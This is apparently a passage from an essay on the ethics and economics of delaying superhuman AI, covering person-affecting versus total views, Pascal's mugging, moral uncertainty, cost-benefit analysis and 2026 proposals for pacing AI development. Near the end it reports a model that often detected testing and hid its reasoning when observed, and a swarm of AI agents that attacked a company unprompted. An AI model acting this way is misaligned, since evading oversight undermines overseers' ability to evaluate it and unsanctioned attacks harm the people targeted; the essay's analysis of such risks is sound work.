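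All of this assumes that everyone receives the longer life, which some forum readers doubted. Suppose everyone bears the risk, but only a tenth of people get 1,400 years and the rest keep their 40. Average life expectancy after a success is then 176 years, so launching raises the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would bear the risk and gain nothing. If the excluded people were mostly poor, giving priority to the worse off would become an argument against haste. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but sets such questions aside.

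### What existing people want

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), a reply to Bostrom and to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. Bostrom helped found the tradition that takes distant generations seriously, and Häggström thinks Bostrom can't now publish calculations that ignore them and then deny responsibility for the consequences by saying he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström holds researchers responsible for which analysis they publish first, especially if the second may come too late.

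Häggström also argues that the models misrepresent existing people, because they measure length and quality of life instead of what people want. He guesses that if you offered the average person a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, they would think you were out of your mind. He considers it paternalistic to reply that such people misunderstand their own interests, and finds that paternalism unacceptable when everyone's life may be at stake. He thinks anyone who builds superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

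Häggström repeatedly uses a 95% risk as his example, which makes Bostrom's results look more reckless than most of them are. In the basic model, launching immediately at 95% risk is best only if waiting would bring almost no safety progress, less than about 0.06% a year. But the objection about preferences doesn't depend on that example. Nobody has shown that most people would accept a 20% risk of human extinction for a longer life, and the models cannot show it because they assume only years of life matter.

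Forum readers raised similar objections, and Bostrom answered some of them. One pointed out that existing people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that the paper covers concern for relatives. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, so these preferences roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

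That concession matters because even modest concern for the future changes the results. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With safety progress of 5% a year and a starting risk of 50%, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 17% instead of 32%. With a starting risk of 20%, they could wait seven and a half years instead of launching at once.

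A different objection concerns how the risk is shared. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. One reader applied this to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this launch is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain launch horrifying, but anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to the gamble, since the survivors could rebuild. The reader concluded that the gamble must be at least as bad.

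Bostrom answered that the 97% threshold only marks where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. The lottery also leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which is worse if equality of outcomes matters. The reader replied that the later models have the same problem, since launching can still come out ahead in them at a risk of about a third.

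The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. One reader thought that inescapable servitude was more likely than extinction if a few powerful people aligned AI to themselves. If one catastrophe in ten gave people 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 88%. Bostrom notes, however, that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher risk of misalignment.

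The harshest critic on the forum compared the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone to avoid dying. The critic said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible morality, and he thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist. The critic granted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends with the present generation.

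## Very small probabilities and disagreement between moral views

The value of a large enough future can outweigh the interests of everyone alive today, even when it is multiplied by a tiny chance of protecting that future or a tiny degree of confidence in the total view. Many people doubt that either should settle a decision about superhuman AI.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal wants to maximise his expected number of happy days, and he values 2,000 of them exactly twice as much as 1,000. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion ($10^{16}$) chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he would break even if the mugger offered 10 quadrillion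 happy days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal could reply that bigger promises deserve less trust, as he does earlier in the conversation. He sees perhaps one chance in 1,000 of getting 100 livres back, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. This reply protects him only if his trust falls at least as fast as the promises grow, and he sees no reason why it should once the mugger claims powers that could supply any amount.

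*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the story without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action affects humanity's future. If that future could hold $10^{32}$ lives, one chance in $10^{25}$ that buying the pint saves it is worth ten million lives in expectation.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that, for any guaranteed good, a tiny chance of something sufficiently valuable is better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, adds the matching claim that, for any certain harm, a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse. Both claims follow from maximising expected value if value has no upper or lower limit.

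Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative to fanaticism is also hard to accept. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of 100 years. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of getting $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and will almost certainly die that night.

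Someone who accepts every swap is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical, while someone who refuses one is timid, because they turn down a vastly bigger prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only alternative is that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last isn't better than the first. That makes "better than" intransitive, and someone with such preferences might pay for a series of swaps that left them where they started. The same trilemma arises for any good that can come in unlimited amounts, including good lives.

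Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which timidity is hard to defend, though it may look like ordinary prudence. A machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and if it does, it saves 1,000 people. An engineer modifies it to save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it switches on, it saves only 999. This is plainly an improvement. Each further modification multiplies the usual number by ten and saves one person fewer in the bad cases. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person has to say that, for some such prize, the small fall from 10% to 9.9% cancels out all the improvements.

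Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) concludes from problems like these that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the alternatives. Someone who rejects it has to turn down attractive trades, and must either judge bets with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. They must also let their choices depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Often they must even reject a ranking of bets that they know they would accept if they learned more. Other philosophers have disputed the argument from Egypt, which Wilkinson defends in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023).

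Recklessness also has serious problems. Suppose a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person would want to give back any prize they won and play again. Reckless people would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who could build a wonderful but finite utopia. The descendants instead use nearly all their resources to look for infinite value, and become ever more certain that it doesn't exist but never certain enough to stop.

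### Limiting value or ignoring small chances

The most natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. Suppose ten billion more years of happy life would bring a person very close to that limit, and they must choose between two bets on a coin flip. The first bet gives $10^{10}$ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Close to the limit, the extra happy years are worth almost nothing, so on this view the person should choose the first bet to avoid the risk of one more second of misery. A limit on the value of the whole world also makes what happens in distant places matter too much. If enough good things happened long ago in other galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value.

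A limit on value, like diminishing returns to resources, wouldn't favour building superhuman AI sooner. But it could strengthen the claims of people alive today if the limit were low or if the value in the rest of the universe had nearly reached it.

Another proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it. The usual version fails because ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, so it would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair it by ignoring only the very best and very worst results a gamble might have, except to break ties. But if the threshold is one in 100,000, creating $10^{80}$ good lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it.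 Bets just above the threshold also remain acceptable, though they are hardly more likely to succeed.

Even a rule that ignores outcomes below some probability threshold would not dismiss a tiny reduction in a large risk. If the transition to superhuman AI has a 20% chance of losing the future, success and failure are both above the threshold. A delay that lowers the risk by $10^{-8}$ makes success slightly more probable, and that change counts under the rule.

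People can still ignore the small probability that their own action makes the difference, but if many of them do, they can together miss a large reduction in risk. If a million donors could each lower the risk by a ten-millionth, together they would lower it by ten percentage points, but each would have a reason not to give if they ignored a probability that small. The EA Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* similarly argues that working to prevent catastrophes is no more a case of mugging than voting in an election is.

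### Whether a cap needs tiny probabilities

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, use home insurance to distinguish reasonable precautions from Pascal's mugging. Insurance is worth buying even though most owners will never claim on it. Any repair to expected value theory should let us refuse the mugger without making insurance irrational. A cap that lowered the risk of losing the future from 20% to 15% would clearly be a reasonable precaution, like insurance.

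Part of the insurance argument could still depend on an improbable future, if a cap were worthwhile only because humanity might settle billions of galaxies. The table tests this for a ten-year delay. With a 20% risk, the delay loses about 500 million lives in expectation if an early success would have saved everyone who dies in that time. This estimate is high because it counts each death as the loss of a whole life. The last two columns show how large the future at stake must be to outweigh that loss on the total view, assuming ten billion people live in each century.

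| Fall in risk, Δp | Future lives needed | Time needed on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $5\times10^{10}$ | 500 years |
| 0.1 percentage points | $5\times10^{11}$ | 5,000 years |
| $10^{-8}$ | $5\times10^{16}$ | 500 million years |
| $1.5\times10^{-9}$ | $3.3\times10^{17}$ | 3.3 billion years |

The case for a cap that lowers the risk by a percentage point therefore doesn't depend on space settlement or a tiny probability. Someone who thinks humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century would expect it to last five hundred years, so the delay would break even on their view too. In the last row, the fall in risk is just enough to make up for the galaxies lost in ten years. The deaths are a much bigger loss, and Earth won't stay habitable long enough for that fall in risk to outweigh them.

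Beckstead's version of the astronomical waste argument makes the milder requirement explicit, with the premise that some actions reduce existential risk "in not-ridiculously-small ways". Bostrom made a much stronger claim in 2003, that even the slightest effect on the risk outweighs the effect on timing. A person who supports a cap for that reason alone is multiplying the value of an enormous future by a change in risk that nobody can estimate.

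### Not knowing whether delay helps

To detect a change of $10^{-8}$ in a 20% risk by counting outcomes, researchers would need to observe more than a quadrillion similar transitions to superhuman AI, and there will probably be only one. (The standard error of a frequency near 20% is $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials, which reaches $10^{-8}$ when $n$ is $1.6\times10^{15}$.) Theory can sometimes replace counting, as it does for dice, but no theory of AI risk is nearly that accurate, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by tens of percentage points.

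Nobody could tell whether an effect this small was good or bad, because any of the ways a cap could backfire might outweigh it. If the smallest reduction in risk justifies a decade of delay, then any increase in risk from the delay is a decisive reason against it.

Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In a simple case, such as taking a different route to the shop, the choice might lead to the birth of a future tyrant or prevent it. There is no reason to expect one more than the other, so people can reasonably treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. In complex cases there are reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. A cap on AI is a complex case, so its supporters can't assume that the effects they failed to predict will balance out.

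One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If all reasonable estimates of how much a ten-year cap lowers the risk fall between one and five percentage points, the cap is better for the long-run future on all of them. If the estimates run from a five-point fall to a two-point rise, the evidence doesn't favour either choice. Beckstead and Thomas mention a worry, which they credit to Andreas Mogensen, that almost any option becomes permissible when the stakes are high and probabilities are this imprecise.

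*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected value calculations. This seems a sensible precaution for governments too. If an estimate of Δp could easily be wrong by two percentage points, a calculated benefit of a millionth of a point is almost no help in deciding whether to wait, but a calculated benefit of ten points is probably still a benefit after allowing for the error. Cluelessness therefore defeats the argument from the slightest effect. It threatens the ordinary case for a cap only if the possible side effects are about as large as the expected benefit, and they could be. In the earlier example of a 20-year cap that lowers the risk by five points, side effects of 3.4 points were enough to cancel the gain.

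### When someone barely believes the total view

Many people are unsure whether only existing people matter. Someone might give a person-affecting view a probability of 99% and the total view 1%. They could act on the view they find most likely, but Greaves and Ord object that if there are many views and the most likely one has a probability of only 10%, this can mean choosing an option that is 90% likely to be much worse.

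The two philosophers prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. They multiply each view's probability by how much is at stake on that view, then add up the results. People lock their bicycles for the same reason, though a theft on any given day is unlikely. But moral views have no common unit. If one view measures average well-being and another measures the total, there is no set rate for converting between them, and choosing a different rate can reverse the answer.

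There is a natural way to compare the stakes on the total view and a person-affecting view, because both value benefits to living people and differ only on whether future people count. Greaves and Ord give an example in which the present generation could give up 0.1% of its well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They assume that humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people per century, so the sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives and the reduction in risk to saving 700 million. The case for the sacrifice on the total view is then 99 times as strong as the case against it on the person-affecting view. A person should therefore make the sacrifice if they think the total view is even about 1% as likely to be true as the person-affecting one.

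Space settlement makes the imbalance far greater. Greaves and Ord consider a case in which present people could settle 100,000 planets by giving up a tenth of their quality of life for a century. They find that a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view would be enough to favor settlement, assuming that each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life.

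Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will take these results as a reason to reject the method. A tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun shouldn't decide anything, however good it would be if that view were true. But they think an honest inquirer should give the total view, or something close to it, a probability of at least 1%, and most people already believe that extinction would be very bad. That is a fair defence of taking precautions against extinction, but it is less convincing when the precaution causes hundreds of millions of deaths.

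The method also brings back the problem of fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas prove that if people treat moral uncertainty this way, and never go against a ranking shared by all the views they consider plausible, then giving any probability above zero to a reckless view makes their own preferences reckless. This is because the overall scale is a weighted sum of the views' separate scales, so if one of those has no limit, neither does the sum. People who choose timidity to escape Pascal's mugger would therefore have to be completely certain that recklessness is wrong.

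### One delay, two methods

Suppose that a ten-year delay lowers the risk of losing the future from 20% to 19.9%. In expectation, the delay also saves about eight million existing people from a failed launch, but it still results in a net loss of roughly 500 million existing lives. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would therefore oppose it.

Let $c$ be the credence in the total view, $N$ the number of future lives at stake and $D$ the 500 million lives lost by waiting. Both views count $D$, but only the total view counts $N$, so the delay has the higher expected value across the two views when

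$$c\,\Delta p\,N > D.$$

| Future at stake | Lives gained by the delay | Credence in the total view needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people per century, 20% risk of extinction in each | 50 million | none is enough |
| Seven billion per century for a million years | 70 billion | 0.7% |
| Ten billion per century for a billion years | $10^{14}$ | 0.0005% |
| $10^{32}$ lives among the stars | $10^{29}$ | $5\times10^{-19}$% |

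With a credence of 1%, the total view decides the matter in every row but the first, where it opposes the delay as well.

A moral parliament is another way to handle disagreement between moral views. Each view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Bostrom (2009) published an early version of this idea, which he was developing with Toby Ord, in *Moral uncertainty*. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* proposes voting by proportional chances, so an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

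In this case, 99 delegates oppose the delay and one supports it. Under majority voting the delay fails, and under proportional chances it has a 1% chance of passing. Neither result depends on whether the future holds a trillion lives or $10^{32}$.

The one total-view delegate can still bargain. For the other 99 delegates, a 1% chance of losing 500 million lives is as bad as certainly losing five million, which is about how many a five-week delay would lose. They would gain by accepting a pause of slightly less than five weeks if the total-view delegate stopped demanding a ten-year pause. That delegate would agree if the short pause lowered the risk by more than 0.001 percentage points, since a 1% chance of a 0.1-point reduction is worth no more than that. Without a bargain, the majority would want the short pause only if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points. Moral compromise could therefore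 produce a short pause that most of the parliament would otherwise reject.

The result depends on details that nobody has settled. If the only options were ten years or nothing, the five-week compromise would not be available. If the delegates also had other issues to decide, they could trade votes across them. Bostrom called his parliament a metaphor that was probably not exactly right, and he left some questions open. The parliament seems a reasonable guard against domination by a view with little support, but it is less precise than an expected value calculation.

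The choice of method matters less when the benefit of waiting is larger. If the ten-year delay lowered the risk by more than about 6.5 percentage points, it would also save lives among existing people, and every delegate would vote for it.

### Votes traded between universes

In 2014 Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong, used the moral parliament to argue that people who partly believe the total view might still put little weight on the resources of our universe. Physicists once thought it more plausible that the universe could support unlimited computation. At that time, a total utilitarian and an egoist could both have gained from a bet. The utilitarian would give the egoist money if the universe turned out to be small and receive money if it turned out to be vast, because extra influence would do far more good in a vast universe.

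Delegates in a moral parliament could have made the same deal with votes. Those who cared most about cosmic resources would have traded their influence in a universe like ours for more influence in a much larger one. A person who honours that deal today would let the other delegates decide. If those delegates cared mostly about existing people, they would judge a cap by its effects on those people.

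The obvious difficulty is that nobody made the deal. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai describes the proposal as acting as if a deal that should have happened had happened, and admits that a total utilitarian may not accept it. A utilitarian who now expects to live in a small universe would lose something by honouring the deal, and as far as anyone knows, there is no partner in a larger universe who will give anything in return. The terms also depend on knowing which kind of universe this is. If dark energy fades, the resources at stake could be far larger than the standard estimates.

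## Whether public policy should rest on this argument

Someone who accepts the total view can reasonably give money to AI safety research because so many future lives are at stake. Whether a government should make law for that reason is a separate question, because a law binds people who reject the reasoning, and the officials who apply it have careers to protect and often poor information. Similarly, many religious believers think their faith is true but don't want the state to enforce it.

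### Citizens who don't share the premise

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments can't base catastrophe policy on the number of possible future lives. Their main objection is that the argument would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for even a minuscule reduction in risk, because it treats future generations never existing as an overwhelming loss. A government that accepted this argument might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies with only a very small chance of causing disaster. It might also keep colonies of people permanently underground, trained to rebuild civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would lose the support of most of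 its citizens.

Toby Ord disputed this in a forum discussion of the paper. He argued that most people who think everyone matters equally, wherever they were born, still accept limits on what a government can demand of its citizens for the sake of foreigners, and that someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can accept similar limits. Ord also thinks extinction may be especially bad for reasons that don't involve adding up future lives, such as what we owe to the 10,000 generations before us. He proposes modest spending on existential risk, more than the world spends on ice cream and perhaps eventually 1% of its income.

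The reply to Ord was that such arguments may well avoid overshooting, but a government can't use them to work out how far a programme must lower the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. A cap on AI would face the same problem. A limit on sacrifice might rule out a 200-year cap, but it doesn't determine whether ten years is too long.

Citizens care somewhat about the far future. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of people judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% among people prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But someone who thinks extinction uniquely bad may still refuse to give up their pension to reduce the risk by one in a million.

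In the forum discussion of his 2026 models, Bostrom said that societies usually decide on a far narrower basis than the interests of everyone alive, since voters care relatively little even about living people in other countries. One critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. The critic also expected almost any politician to call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to lead a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on amenities for the present population than on climate change or nuclear waste, and that public debt may leave future generations worse off overall. He added that his older papers on the impersonal view are even further from how governments decide.

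Both descriptions could be accurate. If so, policymakers should give some extra weight to preventing extinction, but far less than the total view implies.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should treat catastrophes like road accidents or pollution, and pay for whatever saves lives at a reasonable price. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent and the same in every decade, there is about a 1.85% chance in the next ten years of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car crash.

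They expect a programme of precautions to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It would include prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They think it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation:

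$$0.001 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 330\text{ million} \approx 180{,}000.$$

The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, which makes the lives saved worth $1.27 trillion in total. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if only the benefit to them is counted.

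The weakest number here is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley argue is a conservative estimate but don't measure. Given their other figures, the programme would still break even for living Americans if it lowered the risk by about 0.08 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

They also expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to remove almost as much existential risk as a strongly longtermist one. The best precautions already pass a cost-benefit test, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

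The remaining measures, which fail the cost-benefit test, are mostly what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges that would save few people alive today but might let civilisation recover. They argue that governments should fund these only up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the limit would be $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this limit in politics, even after governments have adopted every measure that passes the test. Otherwise, other citizens may fear that longtermists in power would sacrifice them for future generations, and would have good reason to keep longtermists out of power.

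People may become less willing to pay to prevent extinction as the danger grows. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of parents who care about their descendants, a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. Binding international agreements could counteract this. But a government that used them to override its citizens' impatience would depart from the willingness to pay that makes cost-benefit analysis acceptable.

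### What the living would pay for a delay

A strong case for spending money on safety does not by itself justify a long cap, because a cap might deprive people of medicine. The table shows how far a 20% risk would have to fall to save as many living people as would die because of the delay. The figures are for the worst case for delay, in which an earlier success would have saved everyone who dies in the meantime.

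| Delay | Deaths from all causes in that time | Fall in risk that repays it |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7 million | 0.07 points |
| 90 days | 15 million | 0.15 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.6 points |
| Two years | 124 million | 1.2 points |
| Ten years | 620 million | 6.5 points |

Concern for living people, with no weight given to future lives, could therefore justify a delay of months, or a year or two, if the time went into safety work that noticeably lowered the risk. A ten-year cap would have to lower the risk much more.

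The economist Chad Jones has studied the same trade-off in two papers, which the newsletter Platypus Economics explains. (Jones is on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, but he wrote both papers before he moved.) In the main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if they survived, but there would be a one-in-three chance that they had not.

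Whether that is a good bet depends on how much money improves life. One common assumption, log utility, is that each 10% rise in income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. A simple version of the calculation values a year of life at $6+\ln c$, where $c$ is consumption compared with today. The 6 means that a year of life now is worth six times what a person consumes in it. If people use the AI for $T$ years and then stop, the expected value of each later year is

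$$e^{-0.01T}(6+0.1T).$$

This is highest when $T$ is 40. So even people who value their lives at several times their income would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, as long as more wealth always makes life better.

Now suppose well-being has a ceiling, for example because a year of life is worth $7-1/c$, which starts at 6 and can never exceed 7. People should then stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4.4%. On either assumption, they shouldn't use the AI at all if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%. None of this depends on how long humanity lasts, because the number of later years cancels out.

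Medical advances from AI weaken the case for stopping it, because people who no longer want more goods may still want to live longer. About 0.76% of the world's people die each year. If AI halved that rate, living people's overall risk of death would fall as long as the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe was below 0.38%. The 1% yearly risk in Jones's example would be too high even if AI prevented every other death, at least until today's population aged and its death rate rose. As in Bostrom's 2026 models, whether living people would benefit depends heavily on how much AI would extend their lives.

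Jones's second paper is about how much to spend on reducing the risk. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save some 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. That is a bargain, because American regulators value a life at around $10 million. They base such figures on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life.

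At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $33 trillion to the United States, roughly its annual economic output. Safety work that removed only a hundredth of that risk would be worth $330 billion. The method is less reliable for sums this large, since most people couldn't pay $100,000 even if they wanted to. But Platypus Economics concludes from Jones's framework that we should spend a lot more on AI safety, and that conclusion would probably hold even if the price were far off.

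### Could astronomical stakes excuse atrocities?

Some critics fear that a government that took Bostrom's arithmetic literally could use it to justify mass killing. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Olle Häggström imagines that the CIA tells the American president that an unidentified lunatic, at an unknown location in Germany, is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

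An attack that killed all 84 million people in Germany to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of extinction looks worthwhile only if future lives count. On Bostrom's cautious figure of $10^{16}$ future lives, that risk amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives, about 120 times Germany's population. If only people alive today count, the expected loss is about 8,200 lives, and the attack would be insane as well as monstrous.

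Peter Singer made a more general version of the objection in a 2021 essay. He pointed out that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of a communist future to justify their crimes, although Marx never imagined that a regime would terrorise people in his name. Singer did not claim that people who worry about extinction want atrocities. He recommended ways of preventing extinction that also help people in the present and near future, which is close to what Shulman and Thornley propose. The philosopher Émile Torres has used Häggström's example to argue that longtermism is dangerous because almost any harm looks small compared with a future on that scale.

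One reply is that the president has miscalculated. Ord estimates about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, so a full-scale war would have roughly a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe. If bombing Germany had even a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting such a war, the attack would create as much existential risk as it removed, and the real chance would surely be much higher. Governments make mistakes, and anyone whose calculation favours mass murder should assume that the calculation is mistaken.

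But that reply depends on the details of the example, and Häggström could change them so that the attack carried no risk of a wider war. The reply from rights would still apply, since it holds that governments may not kill innocent people however much good it would do, just as surgeons may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. So even if the total view is right about which outcome is better, nobody would be entitled to bring that outcome about by murder.

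But many people who believe in such rights also think they can be overridden when enough is at stake. They might kill one person to save a million, though not to save five. Saving $10^{16}$ lives would meet almost any such threshold. A legal system can avoid this by making some rights absolute, as international law already does with the ban on torture, or by excluding estimates that nobody can check when deciding whether the threshold is met. Either rule would sometimes forbid the better outcome, but that seems worth accepting to deny officials an excuse for violating rights.

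A cap on AI would not be an atrocity, but enforcing one worldwide might involve surveillance or even war against a country that refused to join, and the same limits should apply to those measures. The objection is not an argument for building superhuman AI quickly, either. Häggström himself wants companies to stop racing towards it. An essay in Prospect raises a similar worry about people who want to hurry, some of whom imagine abundance, immortality and life beyond Earth. It draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's work on totalitarian movements that treated people as superfluous to argue that an imagined future can't justify treating living people as expendable.

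### Risk estimates nobody can check

A less dramatic danger is that officials could use huge stakes to defend whatever they already wanted to do. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) gives a clear example of the reasoning they could use. It counts a harm that lasts forever as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

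This rule would forbid superhuman AI forever, since no amount of safety work can bring the risk to exactly zero. But it would also forbid banning superhuman AI, because a plague that the AI could have prevented might kill everyone, so the ban has some chance of infinite harm too. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either, so in practice the decision would depend on which danger someone raised first.

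Large finite stakes are open to similar abuse. A minister could defend a cap by claiming that lifting it adds a one-in-a-million risk of losing the future, or oppose it by claiming that waiting adds a one-in-a-million chance that a dictatorship builds superhuman AI first and rules forever. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, either claim would outweigh any ordinary consideration, and no experiment could refute it. Cluelessness is therefore also a political problem, because people with power can choose the estimate that suits them.

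Governments can't ignore risks just because they are hard to measure, since humanity may not survive the first catastrophe. But they can insist on reasons that other people can examine. A regulator could publish its estimates, let outside experts challenge them, and act only on changes in risk large enough that evidence can help estimate them. It could also give a cap an end date, so that anyone who wants to extend it has to make the case again.

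Even then, the evidence may be poor. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, describes tests in which OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such tests doesn't show that a model is safe, so a rule that lifted a cap after a model passed them could lift it too early.

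In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent agrees that cost-benefit calculation is indispensable for exposing inconsistent policies, but says that no agreed set of principles settles every case. He writes, "Politics do not form a subset of mathematics." Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people who will bear the risk have a claim to take part in the decision.

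### What the 2026 proposals appeal to

The best-known 2026 proposals to slow AI were made for reasons that have little to do with the number of future lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

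The benefits he wanted to protect were also for people alive now or soon. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. By the table above, a two-year delay is worthwhile for living people if it lowers a 20% risk by 1.2 percentage points, so his case doesn't depend on counting future lives. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling better ones.

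His second essay, in November, turned this into proposals for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, as well as before they released it.
- Government bodies or approved outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
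- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
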